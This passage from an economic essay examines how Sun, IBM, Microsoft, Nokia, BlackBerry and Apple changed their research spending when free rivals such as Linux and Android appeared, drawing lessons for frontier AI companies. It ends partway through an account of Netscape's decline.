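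Sun's response was closest to "raise" in the years up to Solaris 10, although its total research spending stayed roughly steady. It cut research from 2007 onwards, seven or eight years after Linux became a serious rival. A study that ended in 2004 would therefore have found that Linux had little effect on Sun's research.

In April 2009 Sun agreed to be bought by the database company Oracle for $9.50 a share. The sale closed in January 2010, and Sun became Oracle America. Oracle ended the OpenSolaris project that year, and outside developers continued the code under the name illumos. Oracle released Solaris 11 in 2011 but laid off much of the Solaris and SPARC staff in 2017. It has promised to support Solaris into the 2030s, mostly through updates to a version from 2018, so Solaris survives as a product that Oracle maintains for existing customers.

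### IBM builds on Linux

IBM had the same reason as Sun to dislike Linux. West found that throughout 1998 IBM's strategists had no plans to support Linux, because it would make IBM's computers less distinctive and threaten profitable sales of its own operating systems. Programmers at IBM Germany adapted Linux to the company's mainframes without official approval. But by early 2000 IBM had promised to support Linux on every server it made, from PCs to mainframes. That December its chief executive, Louis Gerstner, announced that IBM would spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001.

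IBM planned to spend the billion in one year, and probably only a small part of it was for writing code. *IBM's Pragmatic Embrace of Open Source*, published in Communications of the ACM a few years later, put IBM's contribution to Linux and other open-source projects at about $100 million a year. The rest of the 2001 money may have gone into adapting IBM's products, training its staff and marketing, including an advertising campaign called "Peace, Love and Linux". IBM also donated parts of AIX, which helped Linux run on larger machines and meet the demands of big companies.

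IBM supported Linux partly because of its rivalry with Microsoft. It had lost control of the PC to Microsoft and Intel, and had invested about half a billion dollars in OS/2, a PC operating system that failed. Linux offered IBM a system that Microsoft could not control, for much less than the cost of writing a new one.

Linux also solved a problem within IBM. The company sold four kinds of server, each with its own operating system, so developers had to adapt their programs for each one. Linux gave them one set of interfaces for all four. Linux was complicated and still immature, so customers needed help with it, and IBM had a large business selling that help.

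Above all, IBM could earn money from the hardware, services and other software it sold alongside Linux. It kept most of that software closed, and proprietary software still brought in about a quarter of its revenue and a much larger share of its profit. West concluded that a company's response depended on whether software was its main advantage and whether it had other advantages. Sun had relied on its operating system, Solaris, to justify its prices. IBM had services and few remaining competitors in mainframes, so it could let the operating system become a commodity.

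IBM built on Linux but continued to sell its own Unix, AIX, on IBM processors. It released a new version of AIX in 2021. Its accounts don't show how much of its research money moved from AIX to Linux.

This choice also made things harder for Sun. Nokia, Intel and Hitachi were investing in Linux too, and the same article in Communications of the ACM cites an estimate of more than $1 billion a year for all companies combined. That figure may include much more than programming, but it is about six times the rough annual cost of Solaris 10. Sun alone paid for Solaris, which had to keep up with Linux, a system funded jointly by many larger companies. Those companies could earn the money back elsewhere, much as Nvidia hopes to do with open AI models. Total spending on Unix-like operating systems may well have risen while Sun benefited less and less from its own share of that spending.

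### HP and SGI

HP moved HP-UX to Itanium, the processor it had developed with Intel. It also sold Intel-compatible servers with Linux or Windows, and helped fund an open-source laboratory with IBM, Intel and NEC. Itanium never sold as well as HP and Intel hoped, and Intel shipped the last Itanium chips in 2021. HP's successor in the server business, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, ended standard support for HP-UX on December 31, 2025. HP seems to have redirected its effort to machines that could run other companies' systems, while maintaining HP-UX for customers who depended on it. Without figures for HP-UX alone, it is hard to rule out that HP simply cut spending on HP-UX.

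SGI made workstations for film studios, engineers and scientists. It tried selling Windows workstations in 1999 and later built large computers that ran Linux on Itanium processors. Like IBM, it contributed valuable code to Linux, including XFS, its file system for very large files. SGI filed for bankruptcy in May 2006, stopped selling IRIX machines at the end of that year and ended support for IRIX in 2013.

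SGI and IBM both built on Linux, but SGI had no mainframe business and far less income from software and services. Using Linux saved SGI the cost of developing IRIX, but also removed one of the main differences between its computers and everyone else's.

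## Did Linux make Microsoft invest more in Windows?

Windows and Linux ran on the same cheap Intel-compatible servers. Unlike Sun, Microsoft had no server hardware sales to protect, so it competed with Linux only on the operating system. In August 1998 a Microsoft engineer, Vinod Valloppillil, wrote an internal memo about open-source software. It became known as the Halloween document after the programmer Eric Raymond published it around Halloween.

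Valloppillil warned in his memo that open source posed "a direct, short-term revenue and platform threat to Microsoft", particularly on servers. He thought it had benefits that Microsoft could not match under its existing licenses, and expected it to draw programmers away from Windows in the long run. *The Impact of Entry and Competition by Open Source Software on Innovation* (Bitzer and Schröder, 2005) reports that Microsoft eventually confirmed the memo was genuine but dismissed it as a low-level engineering study.

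Valloppillil suggested, among other things, extending the simple, common protocols that servers use to exchange data, which would make compatible free programs harder to write. A company can count such work as research, but it is not frontier investment, because it does not have to make the product better.

### Microsoft's research spending

The figures below are in billions of dollars and cover the whole company for fiscal years ending June 30. The 1998 and 2000 figures come from Microsoft's 2000 annual report, the 2002 and 2004 figures from its *Form 10-K for the Fiscal Year Ended June 30, 2004* (2004), and the 2006 and 2008 figures from its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* for fiscal 2008. Research spending includes the cost of employee stock options.

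| Fiscal year | Revenue | Research and development | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 15.3 | 3.0 | 19.4% |
| 2000 | 23.0 | 4.8 | 21.0% |
| 2002 | 28.4 | 6.3 | 22.2% |
| 2004 | 36.8 | 7.8 | 21.1% |
| 2006 | 44.3 | 6.6 | 14.9% |
| 2008 | 60.4 | 8.2 | 13.5% |

Microsoft's research spending grew about 2.8 times in ten years, while its revenue grew about four times. Stock options distort the middle of the table, since they made up nearly a third of the 2002 research figure and a one-time option program inflated the 2004 one. Excluding options, research spending still grew more slowly than revenue, rising from $2.6 billion in 1998 to $4.7 billion in 2003 but falling from 17% of revenue to 14.5%. A company growing this fast would probably have spent much more on research even without Linux.

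The total also included spending on Office, the Xbox game console and the MSN websites. Microsoft's segment figures don't isolate spending on Windows Server either. In 2004 the Server and Tools segment built Windows Server, but Microsoft assigned the cost of developing the underlying Windows platform to the Client segment, which sold desktop Windows. Microsoft warned that its segments were not "easily separable businesses".

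Microsoft did report how research spending changed in each segment in fiscal 2008. In Server and Tools, it rose by $183 million, or 11%, which implies a total of a little under $2 billion. That total includes spending on databases and programming tools. Research spending rose by 18% in each of the Office, online and entertainment divisions, partly because Microsoft had bought other companies. So that year it grew more slowly in the business most exposed to Linux than in these three.

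### A model of competition in technology

Bitzer and Schröder argue that open-source rivals make software companies innovate more. In their model, two software makers compete on technology rather than price. Windows has technology level x and Linux has level y, each measured against the state of the art, which keeps advancing. The number of Windows users is (α/2 + β)x − βy, where α is how strongly users respond to technology in general and β is how readily they switch between the two products. Each user is worth ρ − cx to the maker, where cx is a cost that rises with the technology level.

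A monopolist that owns both products sets each one's level at ρ/2c. Two competing makers with equal costs each choose a level (α + 2β)/(α + β) times as high. Competition therefore raises the level by half if α and β are equal, and nearly doubles it if users switch very readily between products. The monopolist chooses a lower level because some of the users it gains by improving one product come from its other product rather than from a rival. If the rival has lower costs, as an open-source project may, both makers choose a still higher level.

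This result depends on the unusual assumption that the cost of being advanced, cx, applies to each user, so a company that loses 40% of its users also saves 40% of that cost. That may be true of customer support but not of writing new features, which is why Jaisingh and colleagues reached the opposite result. Suppose development instead costs a lump sum for each technology level, and Linux arrives as a new product that Microsoft never owned. With the same demand equation, Microsoft would choose the same level for Windows with or without Linux, as long as it kept some users.

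The model also assumes each user is worth a fixed amount, so a free rival can't force the price down. Bitzer and Schröder defend this by noting that most commercial software comes preinstalled, so buyers pay little attention to its price. That was a fair description of desktop Windows, which earned over 80% of its revenue through computer makers. But in fiscal 2008 only about 10% of Server and Tools revenue came through computer makers, according to Microsoft, and about 45% came from multi-year agreements with customers, who had good reason to consider the price.

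### The gaps between Windows releases

Bitzer and Schröder used how often software makers released new versions as evidence of innovation. Releases are costly for the maker and for the customers who install them, so they reasoned that each major version must contain a real improvement. They list Windows releases in 1985, 1987, 1990, 1995, 1998, 2000 and 2001. The gap between releases was five years before Windows 95, then shrank to three, two and one as Linux was growing. Internet Explorer's releases, by contrast, slowed after Netscape's defeat. New versions of GNOME and KDE, two free desktop programs for Linux, came out more often once the two were competing. Bitzer and Schröder called their analysis a first attempt and claimed only that open-source entry "appears to be associated with" more innovation.

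The list of Windows releases is weak evidence that Linux made Microsoft invest more in Windows. Windows 95, 98 and Me were consumer products, and few people were choosing between them and Linux. Microsoft's server products belonged to a separate line, Windows NT, which the list leaves out. The list ends with a one-year gap between Windows Me, the last of the old consumer line, and Windows XP, which Microsoft built on the NT line. Because the two came from different lines, the gap doesn't show how long either took to develop.

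The server releases suggest the opposite. Windows NT 4.0 came out in 1996, Windows 2000 in 2000, Windows Server 2003 in 2003 and Windows Server 2008 in 2008, with an interim update in 2005. The gaps between the main releases were about four, three and five years, whereas earlier versions of NT had come one or two years apart. On the desktop, Vista reached consumers in January 2007, more than five years after its predecessor, Windows XP.

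The time between Windows releases doesn't reliably show whether Microsoft was investing more or less. In 2004, during the long gap before Vista, Microsoft described that future version as a significant investment, and the project was so ambitious that the company restarted much of it that year. Research costs in the Client segment didn't fall until fiscal 2007, when Vista was finished, and they fell partly because of how Microsoft accounted for them.

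### What Microsoft did about Linux

Some of Microsoft's server work was clearly aimed at Unix and Linux users. From 1999 it offered Services for UNIX, an add-on that helped companies run Unix programs and scripts on Windows, and in 2004 it made the add-on free. In 2006 it entered the supercomputing market, where Linux was already strong, with Windows Compute Cluster Server 2003, which combined many servers into a supercomputer. Windows Server 2008 added better security and management tools and the ability to run several operating systems on one machine, though the last feature was also a response to the software company VMware.

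Microsoft's marketing against Linux was at least as prominent. CRN's *Linux Makes A Splash*, from early 2002, describes an email that Brian Valentine, the head of Windows, sent to employees the day after Christmas. Valentine wanted them to know "just how seriously we're taking Linux", and announced new programs and sales targets to fight it. Microsoft had also commissioned a study to show that Linux was not really free and that running it on an IBM mainframe was no cheaper than running a group of Windows servers. Its later advertising campaign, "Get the Facts", made similar comparisons. In 2004 the British advertising regulator ruled one of the campaign's advertisements misleading because it compared Linux on an expensive mainframe with Windows on an ordinary Intel machine.

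In fiscal 2003, Microsoft's sales and marketing costs rose by $1.1 billion, or 21%, while its research costs, excluding stock options, rose by $350 million, or 8%. Microsoft's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* for that year attributes much of the increase in sales and marketing costs to hiring salespeople for business customers. Linux can't have been the only reason, but a company that fears a free rival can spend heavily on persuading customers without improving its product.

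Microsoft also sponsored a study of why companies were leaving Unix, for which Mercer Management Consulting interviewed managers at 30 companies. In an interview published by Microsoft (2006), Mercer's John Wenstrup said the operating system's purchase price was only about 2% of the cost of moving, while labor was 80 to 85%. He added that careful calculations often showed Windows and Linux costing about the same overall. Microsoft had an obvious interest in that result, and the sample was small. But the software's price was plausibly a small part of the total cost, which would help explain how Microsoft could keep charging for Windows.

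### Windows and Linux shares of the server market

Estimates of server market share vary widely, partly because some count machines sold and others count money or users. Bitzer and Schröder put Linux at about 40%, but Doug Miller of Microsoft told CRN in early 2002 that it was about 11%. CRN also printed worldwide shipments from the research firm Gartner. *Linux Losing Market Share to Windows Server* (Galli, 2007) reports rough shares of the server operating system market from Margaret Lewis, a director at the chipmaker AMD. *Lock-In and Unobserved Preferences in Server Operating System Adoption* (Hong and Rezende, 2007) uses an annual survey of over 100,000 US workplaces. Its shares add up to more than 100% because a workplace can use several systems.

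| Date | Measure | Windows | Linux | Unix | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–Sept. 2000 | Servers shipped | 740,000 | 31,000 | 164,200 | CRN |
| July–Sept. 2001 | Servers shipped | 750,000 | 70,000 | 123,000 | CRN |
| 2000 | US workplaces with servers | 91% | 7% | 27% (all other systems) | Hong and Rezende |
| 2004 | US workplaces with servers | 91% | 12% | 20% (all other systems) | Hong and Rezende |
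| 2000 | Rough market share | 50% | just under 10% | 17% | Galli |
| 2007 | Rough market share | 70% | 20% | under 10% | Galli |

All of these measures show Linux gaining and Unix shrinking, while Windows held steady or grew. Shipment figures understate how widely Linux was used, because many people installed it on old machines or used one copy on many servers.

In the 2001 quarter, Windows servers outsold Unix servers six to one in units. But Unix servers were so expensive that Windows servers did not bring in more revenue until 2005, according to figures from the research firm IDC. *Windows Server Woos Linux Customers* (Galli, 2007) reported that in early 2007, revenue from Windows servers grew faster than revenue from Linux servers for the first time since IDC began tracking Linux in 1998.

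### Where the customers came from

Windows and Linux could both grow because they were taking customers from Unix and the server market was expanding. Microsoft estimated that server shipments grew 16% in fiscal 2004 and Windows server shipments grew 18%. Windows also gained from the decline of NetWare, an older system for office networks.

Hong and Rezende followed workplaces from one year to the next and found that an average of 1.32% a year dropped another system, usually some kind of Unix, and started using Windows, while 0.39% dropped one and started using Linux. Few switched between the two, with 0.28% replacing Windows with Linux and 0.38% doing the reverse. Linux seems to have gained more than Windows in Gartner's figures, where its quarterly shipments rose by 39,000 as those of Unix fell by 41,200. Both sets of figures can be right, because the workplace survey counts each workplace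 once, however many servers it has, and some of the companies that moved to Linux, such as Amazon, were very large.

By 2006, companies had already moved the programs that were easy to move off Unix. US shipments of Linux on Intel-compatible servers grew by about 53% in 2003 but fell by 4% in 2006, though worldwide shipments were still rising. Matt Eastwood, an IDC analyst, told Galli that the programs still on Unix were the ones companies considered too important to move casually.

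Hong and Rezende also asked why customers stayed with a system. A workplace that used Windows one year was very likely to use it the next, which could mean that switching was too expensive or that its managers preferred Windows. To separate the two explanations, Hong and Rezende assumed that managers learn about a system's quality from experience, and that their opinion is as likely to improve as to worsen. They then estimated how much last year's choice still mattered after accounting for these preferences, and found little or no effect in most industries.

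Among farms, utilities and builders, the estimated effect of having used Windows the year before fell from 2.1 to about −0.1 on the model's scale, with a standard error of 0.6, which counts against strong lock-in. Some other estimates are too imprecise to support much of a conclusion. In finance and real estate, for example, the estimate was 1.4 with a standard error of 5.1, which is compatible with no lock-in or a great deal of it. If customers were free to leave, Microsoft had a reason to keep investing in Windows, because it had to keep the product good enough to hold them.

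Linux probably still slowed Microsoft's growth. Paul DeGroot, an analyst who followed the company, told CRN that Microsoft would be less able to profit from Sun's decline because Linux was "soaking up a lot of that business". But Linux mostly took customers Microsoft had hoped to win, and few that it already had. Server and Tools revenue more than doubled, from $5.8 billion in fiscal 2001 to $13.2 billion in 2008, and the company had $60.6 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2004. Ball predicts that frontier AI companies will have falling income from their product and too little money for the next one. Linux never put Microsoft in that position, so Microsoft's continued investment is weak evidence of what a company would do there.

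### Linux on Azure

In 2001 Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, called Linux "a cancer". In 2012 the company began letting customers run Linux on Azure, its cloud computing service. Ballmer's successor, Satya Nadella, said in 2014 that "Microsoft loves Linux" and that about a fifth of Azure already ran it. By 2019, according to a Microsoft engineer, customers were using Linux more than Windows on Azure. To sell more copies of its database, SQL Server, Microsoft had also released a Linux version in 2017, even though this removed one of the reasons to buy Windows Server.

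Azure customers pay for computing time and storage whichever operating system they choose, so a free one is a complement to what Microsoft sells there. IBM was in much the same position in 2000. Azure's revenue passed $75 billion in fiscal 2025, more than five times the revenue of all of Server and Tools in 2008. Microsoft doesn't publish Azure's profit, but running data centers costs far more than copying software, so profit probably shifted less than revenue did.

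Linux may have influenced Microsoft's investment most through cloud computing. Amazon opened its cloud computing service in 2006 and could fill its data centers with Linux machines without paying Microsoft for licenses. To compete, Microsoft then had to spend heavily on data centers. That is closer to redirecting investment than to raising investment in Windows. Microsoft still releases new versions of Windows Server, but it now also earns money from customers who choose Linux.

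## How did rival phone makers respond to free Android?

In 2005 Google bought Android, a small company that was developing an operating system for phones. The first Android phone went on sale in October 2008, and its manufacturer, HTC, paid no license fee for the software. Android is built around the core of Linux, but Google does most of the development. Nokia, Microsoft, BlackBerry and Apple already had their own phone operating systems, and they responded very differently.

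### Why Google gives Android away

Google earns most of its money from search advertising. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €4.34 billion for illegal practices regarding Android mobile devices* (2018) describes how Google foresaw that people would move from desktop computers to phones, and planned to keep them using its search engine. A company that controls a phone's operating system can put a different search engine on the phone. In 2016, people with Android phones made over 95% of their searches on Google. On Windows phones, which came with Microsoft's Bing, Google's share was below 25%. Windows phone buyers may have liked Bing more to begin with, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

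Google might earn more by giving Android away than by charging for it. Suppose, using invented figures, that each phone brings in $15 of advertising over its life. If Google charges manufacturers $10 per phone and they sell 100 million, it earns $2.5 billion from fees and advertising. If it charges nothing and they sell 200 million, it earns $3 billion from advertising alone. Google also takes a share of spending in its app store, the Play Store, so more phones mean more income there too.

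In Britain, Google effectively pays manufacturers to use Android. The UK Competition and Markets Authority examined the contracts in *Overview of Google's agreements with OEMs and MNOs* (2025). Manufacturers pay a fee for each phone that carries Google's apps, but Google pays them for displaying Search and its Chrome browser prominently. In 2024, the five largest Android manufacturers in Britain all got back at least as much as they had paid, and they also received a share of Google's revenue.

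### What Google keeps closed

Android's source code comes with a license that lets anyone change it and sell the result. The code covers the basic functions of a phone, but not the Play Store, Google Search, Maps or Google's other apps. A manufacturer that wants those has to sign contracts with Google. Few can do without the Play Store, which supplied more than 90% of the apps people downloaded to Android devices outside China. (Google's store is not available in China, so manufacturers there use the open code with stores of their own.)

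The Commission objected to three conditions in these contracts. Manufacturers that wanted the Play Store also had to install Google Search and Chrome. Google paid some large manufacturers and mobile networks to install no other search app. And a manufacturer that used Google's apps could not sell even one device with a version of Android that Google had not approved. Amazon had built such a version, Fire OS, from the free code, and the Commission found that this last condition kept several large manufacturers from selling Fire OS devices.

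The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in July 2018. Four years later the EU's General Court upheld most of the decision but annulled the part about exclusive payments and lowered the fine to €4.125 billion. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds Google's fine of around €4.1 billion* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Google's appeal on July 2, 2026. The judges held that the Commission did not have to work out what would have happened without Google's conditions. The case therefore establishes that the conditions were liable to restrict competition, but not that Fire OS or any other version of Android would have succeeded without them.

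### Nokia opens Symbian, then gives it up

The prospect of competing with free Android helped persuade Nokia, then the world's largest phone maker, to make its own smartphone system free. Nokia's smartphones ran Symbian, which several manufacturers owned and shared. In June 2008, four months before the first Android phone went on sale, Nokia (2008) offered to buy the 52% of Symbian it did not own for about €264 million, and promised to make the system open source. Internet News' *Nokia Grabs Symbian, Will Make OS Royalty-Free* (2008) described the purchase as a way to sell more phones and respond to new rivals such as Google.

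From 2009, members of the new Symbian Foundation could use the Symbian system without paying royalties, and the foundation published the code in February 2010. But Samsung and Sony Ericsson soon stopped making Symbian phones, and by the end of 2010 Nokia was developing the system largely alone.

The table shows research spending for the whole Nokia group, in millions of euros. The figures come from Nokia's 2008, 2010 and 2011 accounts.

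| Year | Revenue | Research and development | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 51,058 | 5,636 | 11.0% |
| 2008 | 50,710 | 5,968 | 11.8% |
| 2009 | 40,984 | 5,909 | 14.4% |
| 2010 | 42,446 | 5,863 | 13.8% |
| 2011 | 38,659 | 5,612 | 14.5% |

These totals include a large network equipment business. On phones and related services alone, Nokia spent €2,694 million on research in 2010, or 9.2% of that unit's revenue, and €2,441 million in 2011, or 10.2%. As at Sun, the share rose only because revenue fell faster than research spending.

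Nokia had plenty of money for research when its position weakened. In 2010 its phone unit spent about twice as much on research as Apple spent on all its products, and Nokia ended the year with €12.3 billion in cash and similar assets. But it divided its software work among Symbian, MeeGo and a simpler system for cheap phones. MeeGo was a new Linux-based system that Nokia was developing with Intel.

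In February 2011 Nokia's new chief executive, Stephen Elop, who had come from Microsoft, chose Microsoft's Windows Phone as the main system for its smartphones. Nokia handed its Symbian work to the consulting firm Accenture and began cutting staff. It could have used Android for free, but Elop later said Nokia had feared a single manufacturer would dominate Android, as Samsung went on to do. Nokia would have been selling much the same software as its rivals and would have had to compete on hardware.

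Microsoft had to match Android's price to win Nokia. Nokia owed Microsoft royalties for Windows Phone, but Microsoft agreed to make support payments that Nokia expected would slightly exceed its minimum royalties.

Nokia's revenue from phones and related services fell 18% in 2011, and the unit's operating profit fell by three quarters. In September 2013 Nokia agreed to sell almost all of the phone business to Microsoft for €5.4 billion, including patent licenses. It does not appear to have moved its phone research money elsewhere, since it reported that research spending in the businesses it kept, mainly network equipment, fell 15% in 2013, to €2.6 billion.

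### Microsoft buys its way in and writes it off

Before Android, Microsoft sold its phone system, Windows Mobile, much as it sold Windows. Advanced Television's *Nokia buys out Symbian, software goes free* (2008) cites estimates from the research firm Strategy Analytics that Microsoft charged manufacturers $8 to $15 per phone, while Symbian charged $4.10 on average. Windows Mobile had 13% of the smartphone market.

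In 2010 Microsoft replaced Windows Mobile with Windows Phone, which had a new interface. It completed its purchase of Nokia's phone business in April 2014, and that month it also stopped charging other manufacturers for Windows on phones and small tablets. Windows Phone still never reached 5% of annual worldwide smartphone sales.

In July 2015 Microsoft wrote off $7.6 billion, most of what it had paid for the Nokia business, and announced 7,800 job cuts, mainly in phones. In 2017 Joe Belfiore, an executive in charge of Windows, said Microsoft had stopped adding features to its phone operating system because too few people used the phones for most companies to write apps for them. He said Microsoft had tried paying developers and had written some apps for them. Microsoft ended support in January 2020 and released its own Android phone later that year.

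Leaving the phone market did not noticeably reduce Microsoft's total research spending, which stayed at about $12 billion in fiscal 2015 and 2016. The company put more effort into cloud computing and into Office apps for iPhones and Android phones, though its accounts don't show how much of its phone spending moved to these areas. Microsoft also earned some income from Android because it held patents that it said Android used. In a 2014 lawsuit, it disclosed that Samsung had paid it more than $1 billion in royalties in a single year.

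### BlackBerry rebuilds its system

BlackBerry, then called Research In Motion, sold phones with its own operating system and a secure email service that companies and governments trusted. Its software could not easily support the large touchscreens and sophisticated apps that the iPhone had made popular. In 2010 it paid $200 million for QNX, whose operating system ran in cars and industrial machines, and began building a new phone system based on QNX's software.

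The figures below are in billions of dollars and come from the company's annual accounts, for fiscal years ending around March 1.

| Fiscal year | Revenue | Research and development | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 15.0 | 0.97 | 6.5% |
| 2011 | 19.9 | 1.35 | 6.8% |
| 2012 | 18.4 | 1.56 | 8.5% |
| 2013 | 11.1 | 1.51 | 13.6% |
| 2014 | 6.8 | 1.29 | 18.9% |
| 2015 | 3.3 | 0.71 | 21.3% |
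| 2016 | 2.2 | 0.47 | 21.7% |

BlackBerry's increase in research spending in fiscal 2011 mostly reflects growth, since revenue rose almost as fast. Fiscal 2012 is better evidence that the company was spending more to catch up, because research spending rose 15% while revenue fell 7%. BlackBerry then kept research spending near its peak for another year, although revenue fell by 40%.

The new system, BlackBerry 10, reached customers in early 2013, more than five years after the first iPhone. It could run many Android apps, because BlackBerry wanted to benefit from the work of Android's developers without adopting Android. Sales were poor, and BlackBerry cut research by almost half in fiscal 2015. It released its first Android phone in November 2015, and in September 2016 it announced that it would stop designing phones. QNX is still successful in cars, so the purchase eventually took BlackBerry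 into a different market.

### Apple keeps its system closed

Apple has never licensed the iPhone's operating system, iOS, to other manufacturers. It recovers the cost of developing it through the price of the phone, which averaged about $630 in fiscal 2010, while Nokia's average smartphone sold for €147. Apple also takes a commission on many app sales, and Google pays it to be the iPhone's default search engine. That payment reached $20 billion in 2022, according to evidence in a US antitrust case.

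Apple did not cut frontier investment when the free Android system took most of the market. Its research spending rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2010 to $8.1 billion in fiscal 2015, or from 2.7% to 3.5% of revenue. In fiscal 2025 it was about $34.6 billion, more than 8% of revenue. These totals include computers, watches and Apple's own processors, and sales growth could explain most of the increase up to 2013.

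Android was free to manufacturers, but buyers still had to pay for their phones. Apple's closest competitors were Samsung's expensive models, which were priced not far from iPhones. Competition from such phones influenced Apple's products. For example, Apple introduced larger iPhones in 2014, after large Android phones had sold well. Apple also spent years suing HTC, Samsung and other Android manufacturers over patents and designs, but the lawsuits did not improve its phones.

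Apple, Sun and BlackBerry all sold their operating systems inside expensive hardware, but bundling protected only Apple, because its customers still preferred the whole product, including the apps. BlackBerry's customers could get better software from almost any competitor.

### Free software, the iPhone or the apps?

The license fee was a small part of a phone's price. Symbian's average fee of $4.10 was about €2.60 at the time, or 1.4% of the average selling price of a Nokia smartphone in 2009. Symbian then became royalty-free, as did Windows Phone, but neither recovered. If price had been Android's main advantage, matching it should have helped them more.

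At the expensive end of the market, the iPhone took much of the business that Nokia and BlackBerry lost. In a memo to staff in February 2011, Elop wrote that Apple's share of phones costing over $300 had risen from 25% in 2008 to 61% in 2010. Free software cannot explain those losses, because Apple's system was closed and came with the most expensive phones. Symbian and BlackBerry's old system would have needed replacing even if Google had never bought Android.

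Android had more effect on cheaper phones, where Apple did not compete. It gave Samsung, HTC and many Chinese companies a modern operating system that would have taken them years and a great deal of money to write. Nokia estimated that the smartphone market grew 63% in 2010, but its own smartphone sales grew 48%. Its average smartphone price fell 21%, partly because it was selling more of its cheaper models. In his memo, Elop described Android as winning the middle of the market and moving quickly towards phones under €100.

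Other phone makers then found it harder to recover because developers wrote apps first for the systems with the most users. By the time BlackBerry 10 and the better versions of Windows Phone arrived, BlackBerry and Microsoft were asking developers to support a third or fourth system to reach a few percent of customers. Being free helped Android gain a large audience quickly, but the iPhone gained one without a free system. The spending records are not enough to separate these causes precisely, because the iPhone, Android and both app stores arrived within about 16 months.

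### Who invests in an open platform?

*Investment Incentives in Open-Source and Proprietary Two-Sided Platforms* (Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes, 2015) models systems that connect users with app developers, and gives Android and iOS as an example. In the model, the owner of a closed system charges for access and pays for improvements. An open system is free to everyone, and the app developers improve it.

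Let v be the value a user gets from the system and its apps, m the number of users, and σ the cost of one more unit of quality. The closed system's owner invests until m·vₓ = σ, where vₓ is how much that unit raises v. When apps are substitutes, developers on the open system invest only until m·vₙₓ = σ, where vₙₓ is how much the unit raises the value of one additional app, which is all a developer can charge for. vₙₓ is normally much smaller than vₓ.

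For instance, suppose an improvement costs $1 million and is worth $5 to each of a million users. The owner of a closed system could collect up to $5 million for it. A developer on an open system might charge only 5 cents more for its app, which would bring in $50,000, so nobody makes the improvement. With 20 million users, the developer would break even. An open system can therefore attract more investment than a closed one if it brings in enough additional users. In the paper's numerical example, this happens when users strongly value having more apps.

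Android differs from the open system in this model because Google pays for most of the improvements and collects much of the benefit through advertising and the Play Store. Google therefore has some of the same reasons to invest as the owner of a closed system, even though it charges no license fee. The model's prediction of weak investment in open systems better fits Symbian after 2009, when Nokia's partners could use it for free and had little reason to improve it.

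Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes also let the two systems compete. The closed owner again invests until m·vₓ = σ, but m is now its share of users, so it invests less as users leave. That fits BlackBerry's later cuts and Apple's growth. The closed owner can even gain when the open system improves, because developers then earn more and write more apps, and by assumption they release every app on both systems. Apple could benefit this way because most important apps came to both iPhones and Android phones, but BlackBerry and Microsoft could not because many developers never wrote for their systems.

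### How open has Android stayed?

Since Android won, Google has published less of its work and published it later. It had always developed the main parts privately, but outsiders could watch daily changes to some others, such as the Bluetooth software. In March 2025 it moved all development into private branches, which are internal copies of the code that only Google and its licensed partners can see. Android Authority's *Google will develop the Android OS fully in private* (2025) reported Google's explanation that merging changes between the public and private copies wasted engineers' time. Google promised to keep publishing the code for each new release, and it still accepts contributions from outsiders.

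Google restricted Android further in June 2025, when it released Android 16 without the code specific to its own Pixel phones (Holwerda, 2025, *Rumour*). Independent developers had relied on that code to run their own versions of Android on Pixels. Google used to publish the source code for nearly every new version within days, but Android Authority reported that from 2026 Google would publish source code only twice a year. Google said this would make the code more stable and that its commitment to the open-source project had not changed.

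The new schedule gives Pixel phones a head start. Google released an update for them in September 2026 but did not publish its source code until December, according to *Google releases Android 17 QPR2 source code* (Keverenge, 2026). The next full release is due in the second quarter of 2027, although Google still publishes monthly security fixes. The developers of GrapheneOS, an independent, privacy-focused version of Android, accused Google of withholding features and security fixes from everyone else. *Google is making it harder to build custom ROMs for Pixel phones* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that they also complained about now having to request some Pixel code through an online form and wait weeks for it.

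Android is still open source. Google cannot withdraw code it has already published, and the license for the Linux core requires it to publish any changes it makes there. GrapheneOS had already adapted the December release when Keverenge wrote about it, and Motorola plans to sell phones that run GrapheneOS. But a competitor that relies on the public code can now be up to six months behind Google.

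Regulators have tried to open the parts of Android that Google controls. On July 16, 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to give competing AI services the same access to 11 Android features that its own services, including its assistant Gemini, already have. Owning Android therefore gives Google an advantage in AI assistants much like the one it gained in search.

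## Why did Internet Explorer stop improving, and what restarted it?

Microsoft, the richest company in the browser market, gave Internet Explorer away with Windows and used it to defeat Netscape, which sold its own browser, Navigator. After winning, Microsoft released no new major version for five years, then started again once Firefox was gaining users. Internet Explorer was free throughout, so its price alone can't explain why Microsoft improved it quickly, then hardly at all, then quickly again.

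### How Netscape lost its browser income

Netscape shipped Navigator in December 1994. Anyone could download it to try, and students could use it for free, but businesses were supposed to pay. Microsoft saw it as a threat to Windows because programmers could write applications that ran inside Navigator on any kind of computer, so customers would have less need for Windows.

The US government sued Microsoft in 1998 over its treatment of Netscape. According to the trial judge's findings, published by the US Department of Justice, Microsoft's browser staff first considered charging computer makers for Internet Explorer as part of a Windows 95 add-on. Microsoft set the price at zero mainly to protect Windows. In an April 1996 memo quoted by the department, Microsoft's Brad Chase called the browser "a no revenue product" but told colleagues to worry about its market share as much as Bill Gates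 did.

The judge also found that Microsoft spent more than $100 million a year on Internet Explorer from 1995, and increased its browser developers from five or six to over 1,000 by 1999. *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope*, by Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, uses emails and memos from the case to describe how Microsoft set up a separate internet division, outside the Windows group, and built it up to 4,500 people to catch up with Netscape quickly. The first version of Internet Explorer was clearly worse than Navigator, but by version 4, in 1997, reviewers were about evenly split between the two.

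Netscape's browser revenue peaked at $54.2 million in the third quarter of 1996, when Microsoft released Internet Explorer 3. By the last quarter of 1997 it had fallen to $11.5 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Netscape Client Revenue, Browser + Subscription, 95Q1 To 98Q1*. Netscape's total revenue still rose 54% in 1997, to $533.9 million, because it sold more server software and earned more from its website. But CNNMoney's *Netscape misses target* (1998) reported a loss of $115.5 million for the year and about 300 job cuts.

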